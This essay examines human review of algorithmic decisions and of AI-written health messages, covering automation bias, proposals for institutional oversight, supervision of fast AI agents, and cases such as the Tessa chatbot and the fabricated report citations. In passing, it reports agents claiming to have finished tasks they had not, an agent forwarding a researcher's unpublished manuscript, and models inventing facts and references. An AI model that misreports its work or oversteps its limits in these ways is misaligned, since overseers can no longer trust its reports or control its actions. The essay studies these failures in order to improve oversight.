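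The tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often by treating information in the county's records as zero, so it showed some workers the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it should not have marked. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case or provided services in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

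De-Arteaga and colleagues say this was partly because the workers had heard the call and could look up the county's records, where the information was still correct. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed and knew how to read the records. New staff who had always worked with a score might not do as well.

The study shows that trained staff making real decisions did not follow the scores blindly, even when disagreeing meant asking a supervisor. It does not show that the workers made better decisions than the tool, because it has no group of cases that the tool decided alone, and its standard, the corrected score, is only an estimate of risk. Many of the faults in the scores were small. Workers also investigated more than half of the cases that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

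This fits a pattern in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without bias tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Most of the other nine used online workers, or specialists doing unfamiliar tasks, and the few that tested specialists on familiar work found much weaker bias. There are only a few studies, but they are a reason not to assume that nurses will behave like online workers.

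### Explanations, effort and training

Developers often try to help reviewers by having the system explain its output. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more with AI when it gave explanations.

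The two analyses disagree, and it isn't clear why. The newer one covers only generative AI, and experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Even if the newer finding holds, explanations may not be helping people notice the AI's mistakes. If the AI is better than they are, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their scores. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more, including one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. A persuasive explanation can lower both *f* and *d*, and whether that is an improvement depends on how good the system already is.

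Researchers can easily miss whether reviewers correct the machine's errors if they measure only agreement. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often people agree with the AI. But someone who agrees with a correct recommendation is not biased, so researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong to detect bias. The experiment also measured accuracy, but its main result, stated in the title, is about fairness rather than detecting errors.

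Effort has a clearer effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Requiring a form for every override therefore probably lowers the share of errors that reviewers correct.

Green reports that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check. He sees more promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. This gives the reviewer an opinion to compare with the output, but it takes about as long as doing the job without the machine, so an organisation that bought the software to save time has a reason to drop this step.

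### A review that changes nothing

Cigna's doctors, as former employees describe them, are an extreme case. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds without opening a record can correct an error only by luck, and is just as unlikely to overturn a correct decision. Both *d* and *f* are close to zero, so the final error rate is about the same as the software's. If, for illustration, 5% of the roughly 300,000 refusals in the lawsuit were wrong, doctors would have signed about 15,000 mistaken refusals.

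Cigna denies that the process refuses anyone care, and the case is still in court.

If the former employees are right, removing the doctors would have barely changed which claims Cigna paid. It would have saved the doctors' time, and nobody could have told patients that a doctor had signed the refusal.

### The argument for removing reviewers

Some people would go further and remove reviewers wherever they fail to help. The argument is simple:

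1. An organisation should have a person review each case only if this leads to better outcomes.
2. Review often leads to outcomes that are no better, or worse.
3. So in those cases the organisation should remove the reviewer.

The first premise is reasonable if review is meant to improve safety, although it may also serve other purposes, such as dignity. But "better outcomes" has to mean more than a lower error rate in an ordinary month. Suppose a system is normally wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. Review then adds 8.5 errors per 1,000 cases. If a software fault raises the system's error rate to 30% for a month, the same reviewer prevents 99 errors per 1,000. With 1,000 cases a month, one such month a year would justify the review, because it would add only 93.5 errors in the other eleven.

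Much like insuring a house, this means accepting a small regular loss to avoid a large occasional one. It works only if reviewers still notice bad outputs in the twelfth month after approving good ones for eleven, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will. A regular audit of a random sample might detect the fault with less work. But it would not protect the people whose cases went wrong before the audit, whereas a reviewer at the hotline could send someone to a child's home the same day.

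The second premise is true of only some arrangements. Human review is most likely to do harm when the machine is better at the task than the reviewer and the reviewer has no information that the machine lacks, as with the fake hotel reviews. It is more likely to help when the reviewer is skilled and has another source of evidence, as at the hotline. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how review would work in any particular hospital or benefits office.

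The second premise is also hard to test in the decisions where the stakes are highest. Experimenters can score people's answers because they know which hotel reviews are fake, but a parole board never learns what a prisoner it kept inside would have done if released. If nobody can measure the reviewer's mistakes, probably nobody can measure the machine's either. Someone who wants to remove the reviewer because there is no proof the reviewer helps would then also have no good evidence that the machine is safe to leave alone.

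Even if both premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion, because they cover only the machine with a reviewer and the machine without one. An organisation could also give the reviewer better information, assign different parts of the job to a person and a machine, or stop using the machine. If a poor algorithm is unsafe because its reviewers miss its errors, removing the reviewers does not make it safe. Green favours abandoning an algorithm when it is too unreliable to use without frequent overrides and its developers cannot improve it enough.

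The argument succeeds in a limited range of cases. If an organisation has tested the system alone, the reviewer alone and the two together, and the system alone does best, even at avoiding rare and serious errors, there is no safety reason to keep the reviewer.

### Deciding whether and how to use a system

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which would move control from individual cases to the decision to use the algorithm. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish a report showing that the use is appropriate and that any planned human review will work.

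The proposal would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they are. For the rest, the agency would ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, it could make most or all of the decisions, and too much human involvement might make them worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people would decide alone. They would also decide alone in mixed cases, unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them.

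Those experiments would start with ordinary volunteers, which is quick and cheap, and then move to the officials who would use the algorithm. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for example by checking whether officials' overrides differed by race. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the report. Green bases this step partly on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval.

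A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows what institutional oversight could add. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer who reviewed its matches perfectly would have to reject 24 out of every 25. The people who chose to buy and use the system had far more control over the number of false matches than any officer did, and oversight would require them to justify that choice in advance.

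*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) combines the two approaches for safety-critical uses such as military intervention. The first step is to limit where, when and how people may use AI in a decision. The second is to add a person in the loop, who needs suitable knowledge, training and support.

Institutional oversight controls the number of errors but does nothing for the person who suffers one. A council could approve a benefits system with a 5% error rate after an excellent public debate, and 50 in every 1,000 applicants would still get the wrong decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI. On this view, it also matters whether the person affected has the chance to understand and question the decision.

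Appeals can fill part of this gap. People who appeal often know of a specific mistake in their case, such as an old address or the wrong diagnosis, so errors should be more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions. If 30% of appealed decisions are wrong, even the reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs reduces errors among them by a third, though the same reviewer might do more harm than good by checking every decision.

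But appeals help only the people who file them, and Green notes that many of those harmed lack the means or the knowledge to ask for a review, and that a remedy may come too late. An agency could partly make up for this by also sending reviewers a random sample of unappealed cases and the kinds of case that proved difficult in its tests. The agency would then decide where to use human review, based on evidence about where it works.

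### Agents that act too fast to review

AI agents make it harder still to review each case. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who face repeated requests for permission from an agent while trying to get a job done. They are supposed to check each step, foresee its consequences and remember the overall plan, but the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

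The problem can also get worse over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators lose their skills because the machine does the routine work, but still have to take over when something difficult goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers may train future systems on the approvals of users who were no longer really checking.

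They propose deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help users regain their grasp of the situation, rotating shifts, training in recognising fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying skill. The proposals come from a position paper that draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, so it is unknown how much they would raise the share of errors people catch. Rotation and practice seem the most promising, because the hotline workers' earlier experience without the tool was probably one reason they did not simply follow it. But none of these measures would let a person read thousands of actions an hour.

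Control over whether and how people use an agent would not be enough if it consisted only of a one-off decision to approve it. An agency can test a risk score on past cases, but it can't list in advance everything an agent might do with access to email, files and payments. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person responsible to keep exercising control by inspecting the agent's work and then revising its written instructions.

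They build on Thomas Sheridan's later account of supervision, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring breaks down when the agent is fast, so the supervisor has to do more planning and teaching beforehand and more learning afterwards. Managers already delegate to employees this way, but an employee has usually absorbed a profession's norms, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. A supervisor has to spell out much more for an agent.

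Baum and colleagues set three requirements for this to be real control. The person must be able to express reasons and exceptions in the instructions, not only a fixed list of rules. The person must also be able to inspect what the agent did in a form that a human can manage, since explanations are useless if there are too many to read. Finally, changes to the instructions must take effect reliably and soon.

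Inspection afterwards can still come too late to prevent harm. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a researcher's agent forwards her unpublished manuscript to six people over several weeks, each time for a sensible reason. She can forbid the pattern once she inspects it, but the six people may have already read the manuscript. She needed a limit in the software that stopped the agent from sending unpublished work without her approval. Baum and colleagues accept this, and present advance instructions as adding to human intervention rather than replacing it.

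A person who steps in also needs evidence from somewhere other than the agent. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. Li and colleagues argue more generally that if two runs of a system leave identical records but only one kept to the goal, nobody can tell from the records alone which one did, and having more people or programs read them does not help. For example, a reader cannot tell from a paper's bibliography alone whether the cited works exist, but can find out by searching for them. Similarly, the hotline workers were in a good position because they could check the score against the call and the original records.

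Li and colleagues offer a rule for how often somebody should check an agent's work on a long task. If each step is correct with probability *p*, given that the previous steps were, the chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is at least *p* to the power of *L*. The rule is to set the lowest acceptable chance and check before the run falls below it. If each step is 95% reliable and a 50% chance of a flawless run is acceptable, a check every 13 steps is enough. But a high-stakes task would normally need a higher target. If the target is 90%, the agent can take only two steps between checks, or ten if each step is 99% reliable. For demanding work, the rule can therefore lead back to the constant approvals that wear people out.

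The rule also depends on how good the checks are. In their example of a 100-step task with eight checks, Li and colleagues assume that each check corrects 99% of faulty work and never spoils correct work. They calculate that the risk of at least one check leaving the work wrong is then at most 3.8%. If each check corrected only 40% of faulty work, like the reviewer in the opening example, the same formula would put the upper limit at about 94%. The calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that adding checks is a poor substitute for finding out whether reviewers catch mistakes.

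Li and colleagues would automate the checks that software can perform reliably and add human checks before serious, irreversible actions. Where the consequences come too fast for a person to respond, they would rely on automatic safeguards. An institution can also limit the danger by denying the agent access to anything that nobody could undo or check in time.

Some organisations will be unable to do this without making the agent useless. Baum and colleagues say that if a high-risk agent cannot meet their requirements, the organisation should postpone using it rather than lower the requirements. They would also hold the person in charge answerable for harm even without fault, which means the person owes others an explanation and justification but does not necessarily deserve blame. That is fair only if the person could have decided not to use the agent. An employee whose company requires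 them to run an agent, and who cannot change its permissions, is in much the same position as the doctor with the batch of denials. Whoever made the agent compulsory should answer for it instead.

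## Trials and failures of AI-written health messages

Checking a text is harder to score than checking a decision. A refusal to pay is right or wrong, but a vaccination leaflet makes dozens of statements, and it can fail to persuade anyone even if all of them are true. Researchers who test AI-written health messages may therefore look at three outcomes: persuasiveness (how far a message changes what people believe, intend or do), accuracy (whether its statements are true) and trust (whether people believe the source). Success on one is weak evidence about the others, because a false message can be very persuasive and readers may ignore a true one if they distrust the sender.

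### GPT-3's drafts before anyone chose between them

In *Working with AI to persuade* (2023), Karinshak, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for short messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. They examined the drafts before discarding any, which later researchers have seldom done. They counted a draft as usable without editing if it was accurate, relevant and an attempt to persuade.

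| What the researchers gave the model | Drafts | Usable unedited | Accurate | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction only | 30 | 4 (13%) | 73% | 40% |
| An instruction and two sample messages | 52 | 16 (31%) | 58% | 88% |
| An instruction, to a version designed to follow instructions | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40% | 80% |

Of the 92 drafts, 22 (about 24%) were usable. Some of the others were merely incomplete because the model reached its length limit mid-sentence.

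GPT-3 seems to have written the most accurate drafts when given an instruction without sample messages, but only because the researchers counted a message as accurate if it made no factual claim. Those drafts tended to be short and casual. With sample messages, GPT-3 stayed on topic more often and made more specific claims, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Its training data ended in 2019, before COVID-19 existed. One draft described a nasal spray against the disease that contained weakened live viruses and that the American regulator had supposedly approved.

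An error like that can be hard to see because it may be just a wrong date or vaccine name in a paragraph that otherwise reads like an official leaflet. Karinshak and colleagues estimated that correcting the facts in an inaccurate draft would take about four words on average, although their scale stopped at "5+", so the true average may be higher.

In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review of the research, Nan (2026) cautions that findings about earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones, which developers have trained to be more factual and can connect to reliable documents. She adds that errors remain, and that their frequency varies with the model, the subject and how people use the model.

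### Comparisons with official messages

Karinshak and colleagues then chose ten of the good drafts and compared them with ten messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. Each of 852 online workers read one message without being told its source. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the workers rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and better argued than the CDC's, and had more positive attitudes to vaccination after reading them.

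GPT-3's messages had a small advantage over the CDC's. On a five-point scale for strength of argument, vaccinated people rated GPT-3's messages 4.17 and the CDC's 4.07. Unvaccinated people, whom a campaign most needs to reach, rated GPT-3's 3.05 and the CDC's 2.76.

The comparison also favoured GPT-3. The researchers picked its ten messages to represent its best work, but chose the CDC's to cover a range of topics and assumed their quality was consistent. With only ten messages on each side, a couple of dull CDC posts could account for much of the difference. The result supports the modest conclusion that a person with GPT-3 and time to discard most of its output could assemble messages that people rated at least as highly as the CDC's.

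Later comparisons are mixed. Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, asked 60 students in China to rate messages on 17 themes about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. The students found GPT-4's version more persuasive on four themes, including side effects and stigma, and the human version more persuasive on one, the convenience of getting vaccinated. With 17 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance, most likely the result for convenience (p = 0.036).

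Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, had ChatGPT rewrite six existing messages to make them "more interesting". Among 138 people, the average preference for the new versions was 0.11 on a scale from −5 to 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference (p = 0.46), although the abstract reports that people rated them slightly higher. The order of the messages seems to have mattered more. ChatGPT's versions scored 0.79 on average when they came first and −1.21 when they came second.

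AI-written health messages also tend to do better in ratings than in tests of what people intend to do. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, recruited 480 American smokers. Some read a serious or humorous 500-word message by ChatGPT 3.5 about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. The rest read about tobacco as a plant. The health messages made smokers think these effects were more likely, but did not significantly strengthen their intention to quit.

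Chang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with about 54,000 participants. It found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing intentions. On present evidence, AI can write health messages that are about as persuasive as many written by people. Claims that it does better depend heavily on which human messages researchers choose for comparison.

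### Does it help if a person selects the text?

If most drafts are unusable, someone has to pick out the usable ones. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this selection also makes messages more persuasive. In late 2022 they ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In two of them, people read a message by the AI, a message by an ordinary person, an AI message that an earlier participant had picked from a set of five, or a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing. They rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

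| Gain in support compared with the neutral text | Smoking ban (1,203 people) | Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Human text | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| AI text that a person selected | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |

Selection did not make a statistically significant difference. Across both experiments, the selected texts moved people 0.94 points further than the unselected ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.88 (p = 0.052). Selection may have helped by about a point, or not at all. In a third experiment, on four other policies including a carbon tax, AI messages again shifted opinion by about three points. That experiment did not include human-written or selected texts.

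Bai and colleagues call the selected texts "human-in-the-loop" messages, but the human only picked one text from five, which is a small part of editorial control. The selectors were members of the public, so a health agency's staff might choose better.

The experiment does not establish whether selection improves accuracy. Readers thought the AI texts came from better-informed and more logical writers than the human texts did, but they were judging by impression. About 94% of readers of an unselected AI text on gun control thought a human had written it. A false statistic stated confidently could also make a writer seem well informed, and someone choosing the most convincing of five drafts might well pick the one that contained it.

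### Chatbots against a leaflet

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot might persuade parents better than a fixed text because it can answer their particular worries. Their randomised trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2026. The 1,297 participants were parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child was eligible for the HPV vaccine and, as far as they knew, had not had it. On average they put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

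The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading official material from a health agency in their own country. The other two spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for hesitating. In one of these groups the chatbot wrote in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and in the other it kept to three conversational sentences at a time.

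Immediately afterwards, all three interventions raised parents' intention to vaccinate compared with no message. The official material raised it by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. After 15 days, the official material and the conversational chatbot still had an effect. After 45 days, only the official material did, and its effect had shrunk to 0.17 standard deviations.

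The main outcome was parents' stated intention to vaccinate, but Sehgal and colleagues also asked whether the child had since been vaccinated. None of the interventions increased the number who said yes. This is disappointing but not conclusive, because 45 days is a short time to arrange a vaccination and the trial recruited fewer people than planned.

The chatbots may have done slightly worse than these figures indicate. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents began the second survey but left before stating their intention, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, but if some of those parents left because the chatbot annoyed them, the estimates could be too favorable. On the other hand, the trial made people read the official material for three minutes. Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would do so at home, according to Penn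 Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026).

The choice of comparison explains some of the more favorable results elsewhere. In a Chinese school trial, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, 49.1% of parents with two weeks' access to a chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 17.6% of parents who received usual care. But a good leaflet might also have prompted parents to do so. As Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on the American-led trial, told Penn Engineering, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." In the Chinese trial, the two groups' stated willingness to vaccinate did not differ significantly, which is another reason not to treat intentions as a substitute for action.

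The leaflet is also easier for the people responsible for the text to check. The official materials were between 589 and 680 words long, so an expert could check every sentence once, before any parent read it. The usual chatbot wrote about 820 words to each parent during the conversation, or roughly 200,000 words across its group. An agency could approve its instructions in advance but not its replies. Giving up that check might be worthwhile if the chatbot were much more persuasive, but in this trial it was not.

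### Vaping adverts that young people helped to design

Involving people in writing a message can do more than make it persuasive. Researchers at the University of Queensland in Australia asked young people what was wrong with AI-made warnings about vaping, then used the answers to make better ones (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Co‐Designing AI‐Generated Vaping Awareness Materials With Adolescents and Young Adults*).

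In January 2024, researchers had ChatGPT write slogans and Midjourney, an image generator, make pictures. Other software combined them automatically. The researchers accepted the first output each time and produced 120 adverts with little human guidance (a later paper from the same team gives the number as 100). Ten people aged 13 to 20 sorted the adverts into effective and ineffective piles and explained their choices.

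Participants rejected adverts whose picture had nothing to do with the words, including one they thought looked like an advert about driving. They also disliked images that seemed too perfect or showed kinds of vape they had never seen. The language put them off as well. One said that it "sounds like my parents", and another compared a slogan to a middle-aged woman's Facebook post.

A 25-year-old researcher who knew the subject then led a second round. She gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus examples to follow, revised its text repeatedly, and matched words and pictures by hand. She checked the results for accuracy, relevance and persuasive intent, and against the teenagers' complaints. Nine people aged 18 to 25 commented on the 25 new adverts. Complaints about mismatched pictures and unrealistic vapes stopped, but some people still found the slang forced. An 18-year-old took a long time to recognise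 a picture of a wallet, because everyone she knew paid by phone.

The improvement cannot be credited to the young people's advice alone, because the researchers also changed the model and the method, and different people judged each round. Still, an expert in lung disease probably would not have objected to the wallet.

The young people sorted and criticised the messages, but the researchers kept most of the editorial control, because they set the themes, rewrote the text and decided what went into the final set. That was probably right, because some of the advice would have made the adverts less accurate. Participants disliked words such as "may" and an admission that nobody yet knows all the long-term effects of vaping. One said it gave people an excuse to think that the effects were "maybe … not that bad". Others thought that definite claims about harm were scaremongering. An editor who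 acted on the first complaint could make the advert more persuasive by claiming more than scientists know. Someone else therefore has to check the accuracy of a message, even though the audience is the best judge of whether it sounds false to them.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (Leung, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 of these adverts, after further changes, with 25 from official bodies such as the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Each of 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 rated all 50. The AI-made adverts did slightly better on four of five measures, by 0.09 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

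The researchers had set half a point as the smallest difference that would matter, so it is fairer to call the two sets equal. The official adverts were also shown without their logos, and the researchers did not know whether young people had helped to design them. Co-design may therefore explain as much of the result as AI does. The participants rated how much the adverts discouraged them from vaping, but the researchers did not measure whether they vaped less.

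### What an AI label does to trust

Readers in most of these experiments did not know that a machine had written the text. In a further experiment, Karinshak and colleagues showed 1,496 people the same vaccination messages with a label naming the CDC, a doctor or AI as the source, or with no label. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had written each message, so they could separate the effect of the wording from that of the named source.

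GPT-3's messages scored 3.93 out of 5 for strength of argument without a label, but 3.60 with an AI label. The CDC's messages scored about the same without a label (3.60) as with an AI label (3.63). When asked directly about trust, people rated doctors 3.98, the CDC 3.77 and AI 3.10. However, their attitudes to vaccination were similar whatever the label, so the loss of trust did not clearly make the messages less effective at promoting vaccination.

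Chang and colleagues found much the same with smokers. People considered the source more credible if they believed human experts had written the message, but the label did not affect their sense of risk or their intention to quit.

Leung and colleagues compared four conditions: "Made with AI", "Made by the World Health Organization", both labels combined, and no label. They found no significant effect of labels, and suggest that young people are more comfortable with AI. That is possible, but their results do not rule out an effect as large as the one Karinshak and colleagues found. Adverts with the AI label scored 0.14 points lower for convincingness than those with the WHO label, with a confidence interval from 0.40 lower to 0.13 higher. Karinshak and colleagues' gap between AI and CDC labels would be about 0.3 points on the same scale. A quarter of the Australian participants also could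 not correctly say afterwards which label they had seen.

The experiments measured only how people react to a label on a sound message, not how they react when they discover that an agency concealed its use of AI or when the message turns out to be wrong. The results therefore don't settle whether a health agency should leave AI off the label.

### The errors that reviewers miss

The researchers in these trials generally removed errors before participants saw the messages. Karinshak and colleagues chose only accurate drafts for their comparisons, Chang and colleagues reviewed ChatGPT's messages for incorrect content, and Sun and colleagues required the revised adverts to be accurate. This was responsible, but it means the results describe AI text after a careful check. They don't show how many false statements a health agency's own reviewers would miss.

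To find that out, researchers would need to count the errors in a batch of drafts, give the drafts to an agency's usual reviewers with the usual deadline, and count again. They would also need to count the true statements that the reviewers had made false, since an editor, like a benefits official, can make a correct output wrong. None of the trials above did this. The estimate that a draft needs four words changed comes closest, but it measures how much editing is needed, not whether reviewers do it.

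Whether a reviewer catches an error probably depends on the kind of error. Nan distinguishes text that contradicts a model's source material from text that adds something the source cannot confirm. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing the draft with its source. An addition, such as an invented study, is harder to catch because nothing in the source shows that the reviewer needs to look elsewhere. Many misleading health claims are also partly true, which makes them harder for people and software to spot. Nan reports that automated fact-checkers both miss false claims and flag true ones.

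AI's ability to write fluently makes it useful for health campaigns, but the same ability works equally well for false material. Leung and colleagues cite an experiment in which a publicly available model produced 102 blog articles of disinformation about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes, including invented testimonials from patients and doctors.

### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

Two public cases suggest how checks fail outside experiments. In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its helpline staff, who had recently formed a union, that the helpline would close. The charity planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa.

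Tessa had better evidence behind it than most health chatbots. Researchers had written its replies in advance to help people at risk of an eating disorder feel less anxious about their weight and shape. In a randomised trial of 700 women, those who used it had fewer of these concerns than those on a waiting list.

At the end of May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, published advice she had received from the chatbot Tessa. It included losing one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Such advice is common on diet websites and can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day or so.

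The American public radio network NPR reported in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had upgraded its system the year before and added a generative AI feature to answer questions. Cass said its contract allowed the change. NEDA said nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have agreed to it.

Tessa gave the advice, and its operator had added generative AI. That addition is the most likely source of the advice, since the researchers had written a programme meant to prevent eating disorders, but no public record traces each harmful reply to the part of the system that produced it. It is also not known whether following the advice harmed anyone.

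The important failure came before anyone used the new version of Tessa. Experts had checked a set of fixed replies and the trial had tested them, but that was not good evidence about what users would read once Cass changed how Tessa produced its answers. Someone with the authority to stop the release needed to test the new version first, with questions that a person with an eating disorder might ask. If its account is correct, NEDA, the charity whose name was on the service, could not have done this because it did not know there was a new version. A user discovered the problem after the release.

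A calorie deficit does usually lead to weight loss, so a reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was true might have passed the advice. Accuracy in a health message therefore has to include whether the advice suits the people who will receive it.

### The citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" report

A printed report should be easier to control than a chatbot because its authors can check every word before publication. On 22 May 2025, a commission led by the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, which had more than 500 references.

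A week later NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that seven of the works cited did not appear to exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on adolescents' mental health, but she told the site that she had not written it. NOTUS also found that the report had misdescribed the conclusions of some real studies. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the references. The health department maintained that the substance of the report had not changed.

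The best evidence that AI was involved came from The Washington Post, which found that the web addresses in some references contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to its citations. The marker strongly suggests that someone used an OpenAI product to gather or format those references, but it does not establish that AI wrote the report's text or invented all seven of the missing works. AI is a likely source of the missing works because language models are known to attribute plausible titles to real researchers, but people also copy references without reading them.

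Human checking clearly failed, because nobody removed the false references before the government published them. AI's part in producing them is less clear. Looking up a paper's title takes perhaps two minutes, so one person could have looked up 500 references in about 17 hours. Checking whether each paper supported the claim it was cited for would have taken much longer and required someone who understood the research.

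The report's claim that rates of anxiety among adolescents had risen may be true even though its reference is false. But a reader who looks for the evidence will find nothing, and most readers will not look, because they have reason to assume that somebody has already checked the references in a government report.

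## Judging control over a health agency's generated messages

A vaccination message is a decision in a looser sense than a benefits office's decision whether to pay a particular applicant, because a parent who reads the message still chooses whether to book an appointment. The European and British rules on solely automated decisions probably do not cover most such messages, since those rules concern decisions about individuals.

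When a health agency publishes a generated message, it decides to tell several thousand people something they may act on. If the message gives the wrong age for a dose, some children will get it too early or not at all. Publishing is therefore a high-stakes decision, even though any harm depends on what readers do next. The model's choice of each word matters less, because a draft can't hurt anyone until somebody publishes it. With a live chatbot, however, writing and publishing happen at the same moment. Targeting is also different, because software that picks which parents receive a reminder makes a decision about individuals, and the parents it leaves out may never know.

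### Stages of control over a text

An agency that wants to control a message can act at nine stages.

| Stage | What a person can decide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the message is for, and whether to send one at all | A goal such as "raise uptake" may reward exaggeration |
| Sources | Which guidance and data the text may rely on | The model may add claims from elsewhere |
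| Prompt | The facts to include, the tone, the length and the forbidden claims | The model may not follow the instructions |
| Generation | Which model to use, and how many drafts to make | Nobody chooses the individual words |
| Selection | Which draft to keep, or to keep none | All the drafts may share an error |
| Editing | Every word of the final text | The editor may miss an error or add one |
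| Targeting | Who receives which version | Some people may get unsuitable advice, or none |
| Publication | Whether and when to publish, and under whose name | A deadline may push out an unchecked text |
| Withdrawal | When to remove a text and how to correct it | Readers may already have acted on it |

Different people may hold these powers. For example, a supplier often decides when to change the model, and the charity behind the Tessa chatbot says it learned this too late.

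Control at one stage does not make up for a lack of control at another. The Pan American Health Organization's guide to writing prompts for public health advises that good results depend on clear instructions, according to Digital Watch's *PAHO issues new guide on designing AI prompts for public health*. But a model may not follow even clear instructions, so someone who tells it to use the national vaccination schedule does not know whether it did until somebody compares the draft with the schedule.

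A person who must pick one draft from a set has little control over the message's content, so they need to be able to reject the whole set. Karinshak and colleagues found about 24% of GPT-3's drafts usable without editing. At that rate, if each draft fails independently, a set of five contains no usable draft about a quarter of the time (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). Newer models probably do better.

### When prompting and selecting are enough

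*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) uses meaningful human control to decide when a person who mostly writes prompts and picks results is still the author of the work. To count as the author, the person must shape the work through their own judgement and reasons as it develops. The number of steps they perform is not enough to decide this, because someone can leave all the wording to a machine and still set the theme, standards and direction, while someone else can write dozens of prompts and merely react to whatever comes back.

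In Cao's example, a user types "generate a cat in boots" and gets a picture. The user can try again, adjust the settings and choose among the results. But the model's default style may make some pictures much easier to get than others, so every choice may fall within a range the user did not set. Rejecting one picture may not change the next. If the system also learns the user's taste, it may keep offering pictures like those the user accepted before.

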